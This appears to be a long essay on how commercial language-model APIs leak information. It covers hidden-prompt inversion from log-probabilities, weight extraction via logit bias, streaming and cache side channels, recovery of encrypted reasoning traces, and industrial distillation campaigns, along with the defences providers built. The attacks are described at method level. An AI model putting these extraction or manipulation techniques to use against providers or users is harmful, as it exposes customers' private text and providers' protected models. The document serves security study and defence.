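where *d* is the share of probability by which the two patterns differ, the same measure as in the fourth column of the table above. If *d* is 0.1, a monitor that flags 1% of ordinary customers can flag at most 11% of extractors. If the patterns are identical, it does no better than chance. The copying of OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding models with ordinary web passages came close to this situation.

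Extraction through logit bias is easier to detect because it takes many biased requests about the same prompts. If the attacker spreads these requests over many accounts, the monitor has to pool records across accounts, which raises the same privacy problem that rate limits did.

Even a good monitor would flag many innocent customers, because extractors are rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, ten of which belong to extractors, and its monitor catches all ten but also flags one ordinary account in a thousand. About 1,010 accounts would be flagged, 99% of them innocent. The provider would lose more customers by suspending them all than by adopting most feature restrictions. Slowing the flagged accounts down, or asking their owners to explain their use, would drive away fewer customers, but would also make it easier for an extractor to keep extracting.

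## 2025 to October 2026: what the remaining numbers reveal

After the changes of March 2024, OpenAI's customers could still get a short list of log-probabilities and bias tokens, but could no longer combine the two to read hidden scores cheaply. Some companies that sell access to open models returned similar lists. Over the next two and a half years, researchers found new uses for these numbers, and in some cases for the output text alone. Some of their results expose secrets, while others mostly help customers check which model is answering and whether the provider has changed it.

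### Hidden prompts and pictures

In 2024 Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta warned that anyone who had mapped the space of a model's outputs could get complete sets of scores with fewer queries. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used this technique to recover hidden prompts. Its method would need only about 4,600 of gpt-3.5-turbo's 100,000 scores, while the network that Morris and colleagues trained in 2023 needed nearly every score in the vocabulary.

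Because they had fewer scores to collect per token, the researchers could use more of the answer. The 2023 network used only the scores for the answer's first token, while the new one uses the scores for up to 64 tokens. This helps because part of a prompt may hardly affect the first token and only influence later ones. In one example, the network could not recover the word "afraid" from the prompt until the model's answer reached the word "fear".

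The table shows how many hidden prompts to Llama 2 Chat each method recovered word for word.

| Hidden prompts | Best earlier method | Nazir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions like those used in training | 23% | 51% |
| Coding requests | 17% | 60% |
| Questions people had put to an Anthropic model | 7% | 13% |

On Llama 3 Instruct, which is newer than 2023's Llama 2, the same approach recovered 33%, 22% and 5%. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's more thorough post-training makes recovery harder. The network also works poorly on models it was not trained for. When the researchers applied the network trained on Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, a method that used only the model's text did better.

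System messages, a company's standing instructions to the model, are the prompts a competitor would most like to see, but they were much harder to recover than ordinary instructions. On a 0-to-100 scale of how many words the guess shares with the original, the network scored 38 and 34 on two collections of system messages and 89 on ordinary instructions. Training it further on 50 examples from each collection raised the system message scores to 51 and 44.

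All the tests of the new network used open models. To repeat them on a commercial API, a customer would need scores for several thousand chosen tokens at every step. Nazir and colleagues point out that removing logit bias would prevent this too.

Scores can also reveal details of a picture. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three open models scenes of colored cubes, spheres and cylinders and required one-word answers to questions such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the scene from the scores for the answer word.

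For one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, a classifier that saw only the two highest scores was right about whether the object was large or small 56% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With 20 scores, as on a typical API, it was right 67% of the time. With roughly 70, it was right 81% of the time, close to the 89% it reached with the model's internal values. Some questions mentioned the object's size or material, but the classifiers also beat chance on details that the question left out. The scores leaked much less about background objects, and from 20 scores the classifiers could not tell their size or material at all.

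A customer who sends a picture already has it, so the leak matters mainly when somebody else sees the scores, for example if an app publishes a confidence figure but keeps its users' pictures private.

### A signature that is expensive to forge

The 2024 papers showed that a model's scores identify it, because they always lie in that model's output space. But anyone who has mapped that space can invent scores that fit it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposed a stricter test, based on a property that Carlini's team had described in an appendix the year before.

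The normalization step before the last layer fixes the length of the internal vector. Suppose the toy model with two columns always has an internal vector of length 1. The vector (0.6, 0.8) then gives logits of 1.2 for tea, 1.4 for coffee and 0.2 for soup. As before, coffee's logit is the sum of the other two. The fixed length adds a second rule. If *t* is tea's logit and *s* is soup's, then

(*t*/2)² + (*s* + *t*/2)² = 1,

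which is the equation of an ellipse. A forger who knows only the sum rule might submit 1.2, 1.5 and 0.3. Those numbers add up correctly, but the left side of the equation comes to 1.17, so they didn't come from this model.

A real model's ellipse has thousands of dimensions. In a test on four open models, each model's scores lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to any other model's. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 7B from the version saved just before it.

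The only known way to forge new points is to find the ellipse first. Five points determine an ellipse in two dimensions, and *d*(*d* + 3)/2 points determine one in *d* dimensions. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, that is about 8.4 million complete sets of scores, while mapping the model's output space takes only about 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues estimated what the queries would cost at OpenAI's prices of September 2025.

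| Model | Hidden dimension | Sets of scores needed | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, if priced like GPT-4 Turbo | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The forger must then fit an ellipse to those points, and the computing time of the best known methods grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension. The researchers recovered the ellipse of a model with a million weights and a hidden dimension of 64. From timings at dimensions of up to 256, they extrapolated that recovering the ellipse of a typical model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years, though they warn that such estimates are rough.

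This is weak protection by cryptographic standards. Doubling the hidden dimension multiplies the forger's computation by 64, while adding six bits to a cipher's key multiplies the work of trying every key by the same amount. There is also no proof that a much faster forgery method can't exist, which is why the paper calls the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable.

The researchers suggest using the ellipse as the secret key in a scheme for authenticating messages. A provider would give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could check the scores if a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it. However, the check covers each token's scores separately, so a cheat could assemble a false answer from genuine sets of scores. The provider can also erase the signature by changing the model slightly. The check needs scores for at least as many tokens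 as the model has hidden dimensions, far more than the 20 that OpenAI returns.

### Token rankings

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) uses only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, without their scores. Three tokens can be ordered in six ways, but the toy model with one column can produce only two of them: tea, coffee, soup when the internal value is positive, and the reverse when it is negative. For a random matrix with seven tokens and three columns, only 352 of the 5,040 orders can occur. With tens of thousands of tokens, the share is so small that one model's full ranking will almost never be possible for another.

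Even very small changes to a model's weights alter its signature. The researchers took 100 full rankings from Pythia-70M, then trained the model for one more step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. The updated model could not have produced any of the 100 rankings.

They also proved that constructing an output matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a class that includes many problems with no known fast general method. The proof covers the worst case, and nobody knows how hard a typical case is. In a small experiment with 128 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, fitting a matrix to 48 rankings worked in three of five attempts. None of the fitted matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original matrix.

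The researchers showed that a large collection of full rankings also reveals the hidden dimension and an approximation of the output matrix (up to the usual unknown *h* × *h* matrix), even though the API returns no probabilities. They add that an API can expose rankings without listing them, because customers who are allowed to ban tokens can work out the order. This weakens one of the alternatives Carlini's team suggested in 2024, replacing logit bias with a block-list, because a block-list would hide the exact scores but not the ranking.

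Limiting the length of the list prevents most of the leak. For Pythia-70M, a list of the 370 likeliest tokens distinguished the model from a close relative in half of 100 tests, but the approximation of its last layer stayed poor until the list reached about 16,000. The paper suggests a limit equal to the hidden dimension, 512 in this case, which was enough to tell the two models apart. Such a limit would make the hidden dimension public. Larger models seem to need longer lists for the signature to work. Distinguishing Olmo 3 8B from its own fine-tuned version took 2,481 tokens in one test. Today's lists of 20 are therefore too short to leak the matrix this way or to serve as a signature.

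### Noticing that a model has changed

Most customers want to know whether the model they are using now is the one they tested last month. This is a simpler question than which model wrote an answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) answer it by sending the letter "x" as a prompt, requesting one token, recording its list of log-probabilities, and repeating.

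Identical requests return different log-probabilities, partly because the service batches requests together and partly because it uses many machines. The researchers therefore average each token's log-probability over several requests and compare the averages from two periods. This helps customers detect a changed model despite the noise, much as averaging helped Kocher recover secret keys from noisy timings.

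They compared this method with two others on 290 altered versions of five open models. One gives the model 100 algebra questions and tracks its accuracy. The other, Model Equality Testing by Gao and others, compares samples of longer text. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao's team had used it to show that a third of the Llama services they audited deviated from the published weights. In the table, the detection score is the chance that a method rates an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

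| Method | Detection score | Smallest share of removed weights it reliably noticed | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | 1 in 1,024, the smallest tested | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Comparing longer text | 0.67 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

The new method could also detect a single step of further training. All three methods struggled to detect small amounts of LoRA, a kind of retraining that takes less compute, because it changes the model much less.

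The team then checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. It found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The changes are only suspected because the team had no independent record of what the providers had done. xAI and Fireworks did not reply to its questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

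A provider could defeat this monitoring by recognizing the test prompt and always answering it from the old model. It could also refuse requests for very short outputs. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The minimum makes each check more expensive, whatever OpenAI's reason for it was.

Two months after that paper, much of the same team showed in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) that text alone could be enough to detect a change to a model. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. At a temperature of 0, tiny variations in the computation make the answer switch between them. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. The team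 found such prompts on 78% of the 131 endpoints it searched.

Monitoring this way cost about $2.20 a year for a detection score of 0.90. The next-best method that uses only text cost $67 a year and scored 0.88. Over 23 days, the team found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another.

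By 2026, customers could still do much of their auditing without log-probabilities. It cost about 16 times as much, but still only a few dollars a year. This weakens an argument for returning log-probabilities, which in 2024 had seemed necessary for auditing.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a case neither method was designed for, in which a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. It also uses only text. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in API charges. When one request in ten went to a substitute, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints. The auditor needs a copy of the promised model for comparison, so the audit works only for models with open weights.

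### The number format behind the scores

Computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so they can represent only certain values, and the gaps between those values widen as the numbers grow. Between 16 and 32, the gaps are about 0.000002 in FP32, the common 32-bit format, and 0.125 in BF16, a 16-bit format that saves memory and computing time.

The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits. If all the logits lie between 16 and 32 and the provider stores them in BF16, every difference is a multiple of 0.125, a pattern very unlikely to appear by chance in 20 numbers. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) showed that one request returning 20 log-probabilities is enough to distinguish FP32, BF16, FP16 (another 16-bit format) and the 8-bit FP8.

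| Models | Format of the logits |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | FP32 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | BF16 |
| Gemini 2.0 | FP32 |

The finding applies only to the logits, and a provider may use other formats elsewhere in the model. A competitor learns little from it except that OpenAI may have changed how it builds or runs its models between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A customer could use the same test to detect an unannounced switch to a cheaper format. Adding a little random noise to the returned numbers would hide the pattern, but averaging repeated responses would remove the noise unless it were keyed, like that of Boyle and colleagues.

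### A leak in the rounding

Rounding also causes a leak that requires no log-probabilities. Adding the same constant to all of a model's logits changes neither the probabilities nor which token has the highest logit after a customer's biases are added, so in exact arithmetic no number of queries can reveal the constant. Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that, because real software rounds, the choice of token can reveal it.

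Suppose the toy model runs on a calculator that keeps only three digits. Tea has a logit of 9.00 and coffee 8.00, and a customer gives coffee a bias of 1.04. Coffee wins, 9.04 to 9.00. Raising both logits by 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, but coffee's total of 10.04 is now rounded to 10.0, which ties with tea, so the software may pick tea. The same bias can therefore produce a different answer when the hidden logits are larger.

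Chen and Gong tested three widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. With a small Qwen model, they recovered the original logits exactly for all 128 prompts on each program, using an average of about 119 requests per prompt. On a tiny model with 260,000 weights, they recovered the whole output matrix from text alone, up to the same unknown *h* × *h* matrix as in 2024. This included a component that the probabilities don't determine. They used only about 2% of the queries to find the constants, and the rest to find the relative scores that earlier methods already recovered.

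An outsider therefore gains little, only one extra number per prompt on top of information that was already obtainable at a much higher price. The researchers also ran every test on their own machines. The method needs the logits to stay the same from one request to the next, and 15 of 16 recovered values changed when the researchers processed the same prompts in batches of four instead of one. A busy commercial service varies its batches constantly, so it is an open question whether the leak works there.

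The finding matters more for what it implies about proofs of safety. Kocher's timing attack left the mathematics of RSA intact and exploited the time a computer took to carry it out. Here, too, the mathematics is correct, and the constant can't be learned from an ideal model. But Kocher had to measure something outside the answer, while this leak is in the answer itself, so a provider can't hide it by controlling response times. Carlini's team had assumed in 2024 that the API was a perfect oracle, which excludes such leaks. Lucky Thirteen had exposed a similar gap between proof and software in TLS.

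The fix is to subtract the largest logit from all the logits before adding any bias, which removes the constant. In the calculator example, both versions become 0 for tea and −1 for coffee, so the same bias always gives the same answer. In Chen and Gong's test, the original software gave different answers in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons between models that differed only by a constant. Subtracting before adding the bias reduced that number to zero, while subtracting afterward changed nothing because the rounding had already happened.

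Ordinary customers should hardly notice the change. It altered none of the chosen tokens in a test with 9,216 random biases, but it altered 369 in a test with 3,168 biases set very close to the point where two tokens tie. Moving the subtraction ahead of other settings, such as repetition penalties, which discourage a model from reusing words, could also change the effect of those that depend on the size of the logits. When the paper appeared, the researchers were still preparing to notify the developers of the three programs.

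## 2024 to November 2026: streaming, caching and encrypted reasoning

So far, the leaks in model APIs have come from the numbers or words in the answers. Streaming and caching leak information through the way answers are delivered, so someone who never sees an answer can still learn something. These leaks mostly expose customers. Encrypted reasoning blocks, which caused the largest dispute of 2026 about what an API should return, exposed both customers and providers.

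### What packet sizes give away

When a service streams an answer, the size of each encrypted packet reveals the length of the token, or small group of tokens, inside it, much as message length revealed secrets in the CRIME attack. Suppose the toy model's service adds 100 bytes of packaging to every token. "Tea" travels as 103 bytes, "soup" as 104 and "coffee" as 106, so anyone who can watch the connection, such as a Wi-Fi operator, can read the answer without breaking the encryption.

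A real vocabulary has thousands of tokens of each common length, so one packet size reveals little about the text. But a sentence of twenty tokens gives a sequence of twenty lengths, and far fewer plausible sentences fit that sequence. In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) trained language models to guess the text from such sequences, using encrypted traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. They reconstructed 29% of the assistants' responses accurately and identified the topic of 55%. The lengths come from the assistant's side of the chat, but an answer usually makes the question obvious.

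The usual remedy is padding, filler that hides the true length. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies' websites, began adding a random amount of padding to each streamed message in March 2024. If the toy service adds 0 to 30 extra bytes, a 110-byte packet could hold any of the three words.

In November 2025, two Microsoft researchers, McDonald and Bar Or, published *Whisper Leak*. They studied whether an observer could use the sizes of packets and the gaps between them to tell if an encrypted chat was about one chosen subject, a narrower goal than reconstructing the text. Their example was the legality of money laundering, which they mixed with unrelated everyday questions. On many of the 28 models they tested, their classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target chats caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

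That score can mislead, because a real observer sees very few chats on the chosen subject and false alarms outnumber the targets, as they do for a monitor looking for extractors. McDonald and Bar Or therefore also estimated performance with one target in every 10,000 chats. For many of the models, the classifier could be set strictly enough to raise no false alarms and still catch 5% to 20% of the target chats. A government looking for people to question would not need to catch them all. The test compared one subject with questions about everything else, and I expect it would be harder to separate that subject from neighboring ones, such as tax law.

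Providers responded by adding more padding. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service added a field of random text of varying length to each streamed message, and Mistral added something similar. Microsoft said its own tests showed that the change weakened the attack enough that it was no longer a practical risk. McDonald and Bar Or had tried random padding, sending tokens in groups, and injecting dummy packets, and found that each made the classifier less effective but none stopped it. According to OpenAI's documentation, customers can turn the padding off to save bandwidth if they trust the network between themselves and OpenAI.

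Random padding adds noise, and attackers averaged noise away in the timing attacks on RSA. Padding should work better here because a user's chat normally happens once and an observer can't ask for it again, though a long answer still gives the observer hundreds of packets, all shaped by the same subject. Sending packets of one size at fixed intervals, the equivalent of constant-time code, would remove most of the signal, but it would delay tokens that were ready, and customers use streaming to get tokens sooner.

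### Caches that customers shared

A fast reply from a cache can expose another customer's prompt only if customers share the cache. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for sharing by comparing response times for prompts that should be cached with those for prompts that should not, much as TVLA tests smart cards. They found that customers shared a cache at seven providers, including OpenAI.

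The leak is narrow because timing can only confirm a guess, and the guess has to match the other customer's prompt from its first word.

Gu and colleagues told the providers before publishing, and at least five made changes, such as giving each organization its own cache. Companies that happen to use the same opening can then no longer benefit from each other's requests, but the loss should be small, since the long openings that customers repeat thousands of times are mostly their own instructions. Slowing down the cached replies would have been a worse fix because it would have removed the speed advantage of caching. It also would not have hidden cache hits at OpenAI, whose responses state how many tokens came from the cache.

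The audit also found that OpenAI's embedding model was probably decoder-only, which OpenAI had not published. In a decoder-only model like GPT, the internal values for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a service can reuse its work on a shared beginning whatever comes afterward. In a model like BERT, every token's values depend on the whole text, so changing the last word makes all of the stored work unusable. Replies from the embedding model came faster when only the beginning of a text matched an earlier one, as expected from a decoder-only model.

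This reveals one fact about an architecture and none of the weights. The other streaming and caching results concern only customers' text. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defenses on production services less than half as often as they test attacks. Customers therefore rely largely on the providers' own checks of padding and separate caches.

### Reasoning that customers store but cannot read

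Since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, the strongest models have written out their reasoning before answering. Providers usually show customers only a summary of this text, or nothing, mainly to hinder distillation, which is training a student model on another model's outputs. The reasoning is useful for this because it shows the student how to reach an answer. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, describes the copying of written reasoning as one of the most urgent forms of the problem.

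*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic trained student models on either the full text or summaries of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, then tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The student trained on the full text solved 80.4% and the one trained on summaries solved 71.8%, so the first failed on about 30% fewer problems. The result is further evidence that the 2023 study by Gudibande and others, which found that imitators pick up little beyond style, is out of date.

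A model in the middle of a long task needs its earlier reasoning when the next request arrives, so the provider can't discard it. Providers return the reasoning as encrypted text, which the customer's software can't read but keeps and sends back with each request, so that the provider doesn't have to store it.

In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported recovering the readable text of encrypted reasoning blocks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with a model, including these blocks. The researchers recovered 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, from 315,320 blocks in public repositories, according to the paper's abstract (reprinted in Schneier 2026, *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*).

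That is about one credential in every 1,700 blocks. The rate is low, but the developers had no way to check what they were publishing. Like the companies that stored embeddings without the original documents, they had assumed that nobody could steal text that nobody could read. According to the abstract, the hidden reasoning sometimes contained hazardous information even when the model had refused the request in its visible answer. The team told the providers before publishing and proposed both cryptographic and system-level fixes.

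### The distillation campaigns

By then providers were complaining about large-scale distillation. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, replacements for politically sensitive ones |
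| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests. The three campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer could reach, so a limit on each account would have caught very little. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and thousands of variations on one prompt. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

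The US government took up the complaint. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a White House memorandum of April 23 found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. In a joint advisory on September 8, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, as SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The agencies said the campaigns had begun by late 2024 and had also targeted GPT, Gemini and Grok.

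Some observers doubted that this justified new restrictions. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argued that policymakers should first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in July that technology could also address the problem (Semafor, *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026).

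On September 30, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI found dates from the first week of July, before the August paper appeared. OpenAI says the operators manipulated interactions with its models until the models revealed protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption, compromising a database or accessing stored conversations.

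Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack also left the private key secret. In both cases, the service that held the key revealed the plaintext, even though the cipher was not broken.

OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence of the link. Anthropic gave more detail in February, including request metadata that it said matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it did not publish the records. Outsiders have to take both attributions largely on trust.

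### The defenses of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, says early evidence suggests that new measures cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same claim, quoting the number of extracted reasoning tokens as "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

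Anthropic describes three layers of defense against reasoning extraction. The first restricts who can use a block of reasoning and in what setting. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the earlier part of a conversation, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning is available only to the organization that made the request. Providers had limited cache sharing to a single organization a year or two earlier. The second layer is two classifiers that look for attempts to extract reasoning and block them. The third makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive, with tighter usage limits for persistent accounts and, since September 24, a charge for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

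OpenAI followed on November 20 with *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which describes a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI now ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and that the API drops the reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message. Filters also check the data that a model passes to outside tools. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) specifies that these figures are averages.

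Anthropic estimated how much data real distillers still collect, which is what it ultimately cares about, but it can count only the traffic it recognizes as distillation. A distiller who passed as an ordinary customer would make the figure look better. The estimate is also wide, since distillers may still collect anywhere from a hundredth to a tenth of what they did before. OpenAI measured success against attacks it chose itself, which is easier to repeat and compare but gives little information about attacks it didn't think of. The training defense for small networks also passed its designers' tests before other researchers broke it.

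If attempts are independent, a success rate of *p* means 1/*p* attempts per success on average, so the fall to 0.2% raises the average from about 2 attempts to 500. That is a 270-fold increase, much more than the roughly 12-fold increase in attack cost that followed OpenAI's logit bias change in 2024. A company with thousands of accounts could still make that many attempts if failed ones were free and nobody noticed them. Blocking therefore depends on banning accounts and charging for blocked requests, much as TLS depended on ending the session after each wrong guess. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a weak source because it is an automatically generated brief, reports that OpenAI bans between thousands and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. It also reports a smaller drop in the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request, from 22.9%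 to 0.9%.

### What developers and providers pay

According to 许, Anthropic acknowledges that developers need to update some integrations because of the ban on editing conversation history. Programs edit history for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long session or correcting a mistaken instruction. With OpenAI's models, a program that does this now loses the reasoning that came after the edited passage, and the model has to continue without it.

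The classifiers also block some innocent requests. Anthropic puts the rate below 0.1%, and it charges for blocked requests only where a safeguard stays below that rate. A customer who sends a million requests a month could still have up to 1,000 innocent requests blocked and would pay for each.

O'Shei's more basic objection is that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an automated system did and why. He concedes that written reasoning is not always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and a developer who can't see it may find out only after the agent has done something destructive. A summary helps, but the provider decides what goes into it.

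Providers also lose money by refusing distillers' traffic. Anthropic told customers and rivals that it had given up "meaningful" revenue this way, and 许 puts the refused traffic at trillions of tokens. Distillers pay like other customers, so a provider that does nothing earns more in the short run. Anthropic argues that its efforts could achieve little if other providers don't act, because distillers would move to less protected models. It says that it is concerned about safety as well as competition, and that distilled models have been released without proportionate safeguards. It gives the Chinese company Zhipu as an example, accusing it of distilling the hacking abilities of leading US models.

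*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes a way to return readable reasoning. The provider rewrites the reasoning before the customer sees it, keeping the answer correct and the text coherent while making it less useful for training. Simply instructing a language model to rewrite the text had a strong effect and did not make the original model's answers worse. The rewriting can also plant a watermark that is detectable in a student model trained on the text, with almost no false alarms. Rewritten reasoning would help a customer who wants to follow the argument, but it would help less with O'Shei's problem, since a developer investigating a failure wants to know what the model actually wrote.

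It is unclear how long these measures will keep a determined competitor behind. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's experiments on coding and defensive security, student models trained on exact reasoning stayed ahead of those trained on summaries, even after a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. A heavier round might narrow the gap, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that a student's ability depends on the computing power available to train it as well as on the outputs collected. Hidden reasoning is also only part of what distillers want. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, and the coding and tool use it sought appear in the answers that every customer receives.

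## December 2026: weighing each feature's use against its leak

While providers were defending hidden reasoning in 2026, customers of their strongest models were also losing access to log-probabilities. Many companies that host open-weight models, which anyone can download, still returned log-probabilities. A provider deciding what its API should return has to weigh how customers use a feature against what outsiders have learned through it, and published advice on how to do that conflicts.

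### What providers offer

In October 2026, OpenAI's API reference still listed both settings used together in the 2024 extractions, with a warning that newer reasoning models may not support every setting.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Customers can switch reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, the two most capable models in the guide. Those two therefore never return log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's changelog, the restriction began with Astra's release on September 3, and the November 17 entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't announce that the restriction has been lifted.

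Customers had noticed the pattern earlier. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user who wanted a confidence score asked whether logprobs would come back, and another replied that no reasoning model had offered them since OpenAI's first one in 2024. But users in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* found that GPT-5.1 still returned some.

The status of logit bias is less clear. *OpenAI Chat Completions*, an unofficial reference page, lists it among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject, but OpenAI's GPT-6 guide doesn't tell developers to remove it.

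Google has added access to log-probabilities and, it appears, also removed it. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers, and said they meant the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer reported that requests to two preview models had worked until that day and then failed with a message that the feature was unsupported. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, had the same problem with newer models, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still worked, and asked whether it was a bug or a decision. Another customer found that Google's newer programming interface had no fields for log-probabilities (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*). The reports of missing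 support come from customers, and none covers a model newer than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

Anthropic has never offered logit bias. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities from ten providers, which did not include Anthropic or Google. xAI was one of the ten, and all of its models on the OpenRouter gateway returned log-probabilities in lists of eight. Fireworks and Microsoft's Azure returned lists of five, and the other providers returned lists of 20. Weights & Biases, which sells machine-learning tools and also hosts models, lists both log-probabilities and logit bias in its API documentation.

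The broadest count of endpoints offering log-probabilities dates from December 2025. OpenRouter then listed 813 endpoints, each a model served by one provider. Of the 710 that answered a simple request, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities when asked. The count weights rarely used and popular endpoints equally, so it doesn't show what share of customers had the feature. Nobody appears to have repeated the count since OpenAI and Google withdrew the feature from newer models.

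### Uses, leaks and restrictions

The table lists the least drastic change known to close each leak, or the closest to it where nothing closes it completely.

| Feature | Who needs it | What it has been shown to reveal | Smallest restriction that closes the leak | What the restriction costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities that logit bias can change | Programs that score a fixed set of labels | The width and last layer of commercial models | Return the scores as they were before the bias | No scores for labels outside the top 20 |
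| A short list of log-probabilities | Programs that act only on confident answers; customers watching for model changes | Number format; details of a picture; signs that the model has changed | Removal | No direct measure of confidence; monitoring costs more |
| Logit bias with text only | Developers who ban words or steer style | The last layer, at about ten times the earlier price | Removal; a limit on biased requests per prompt raises the price further | Less control over wording |
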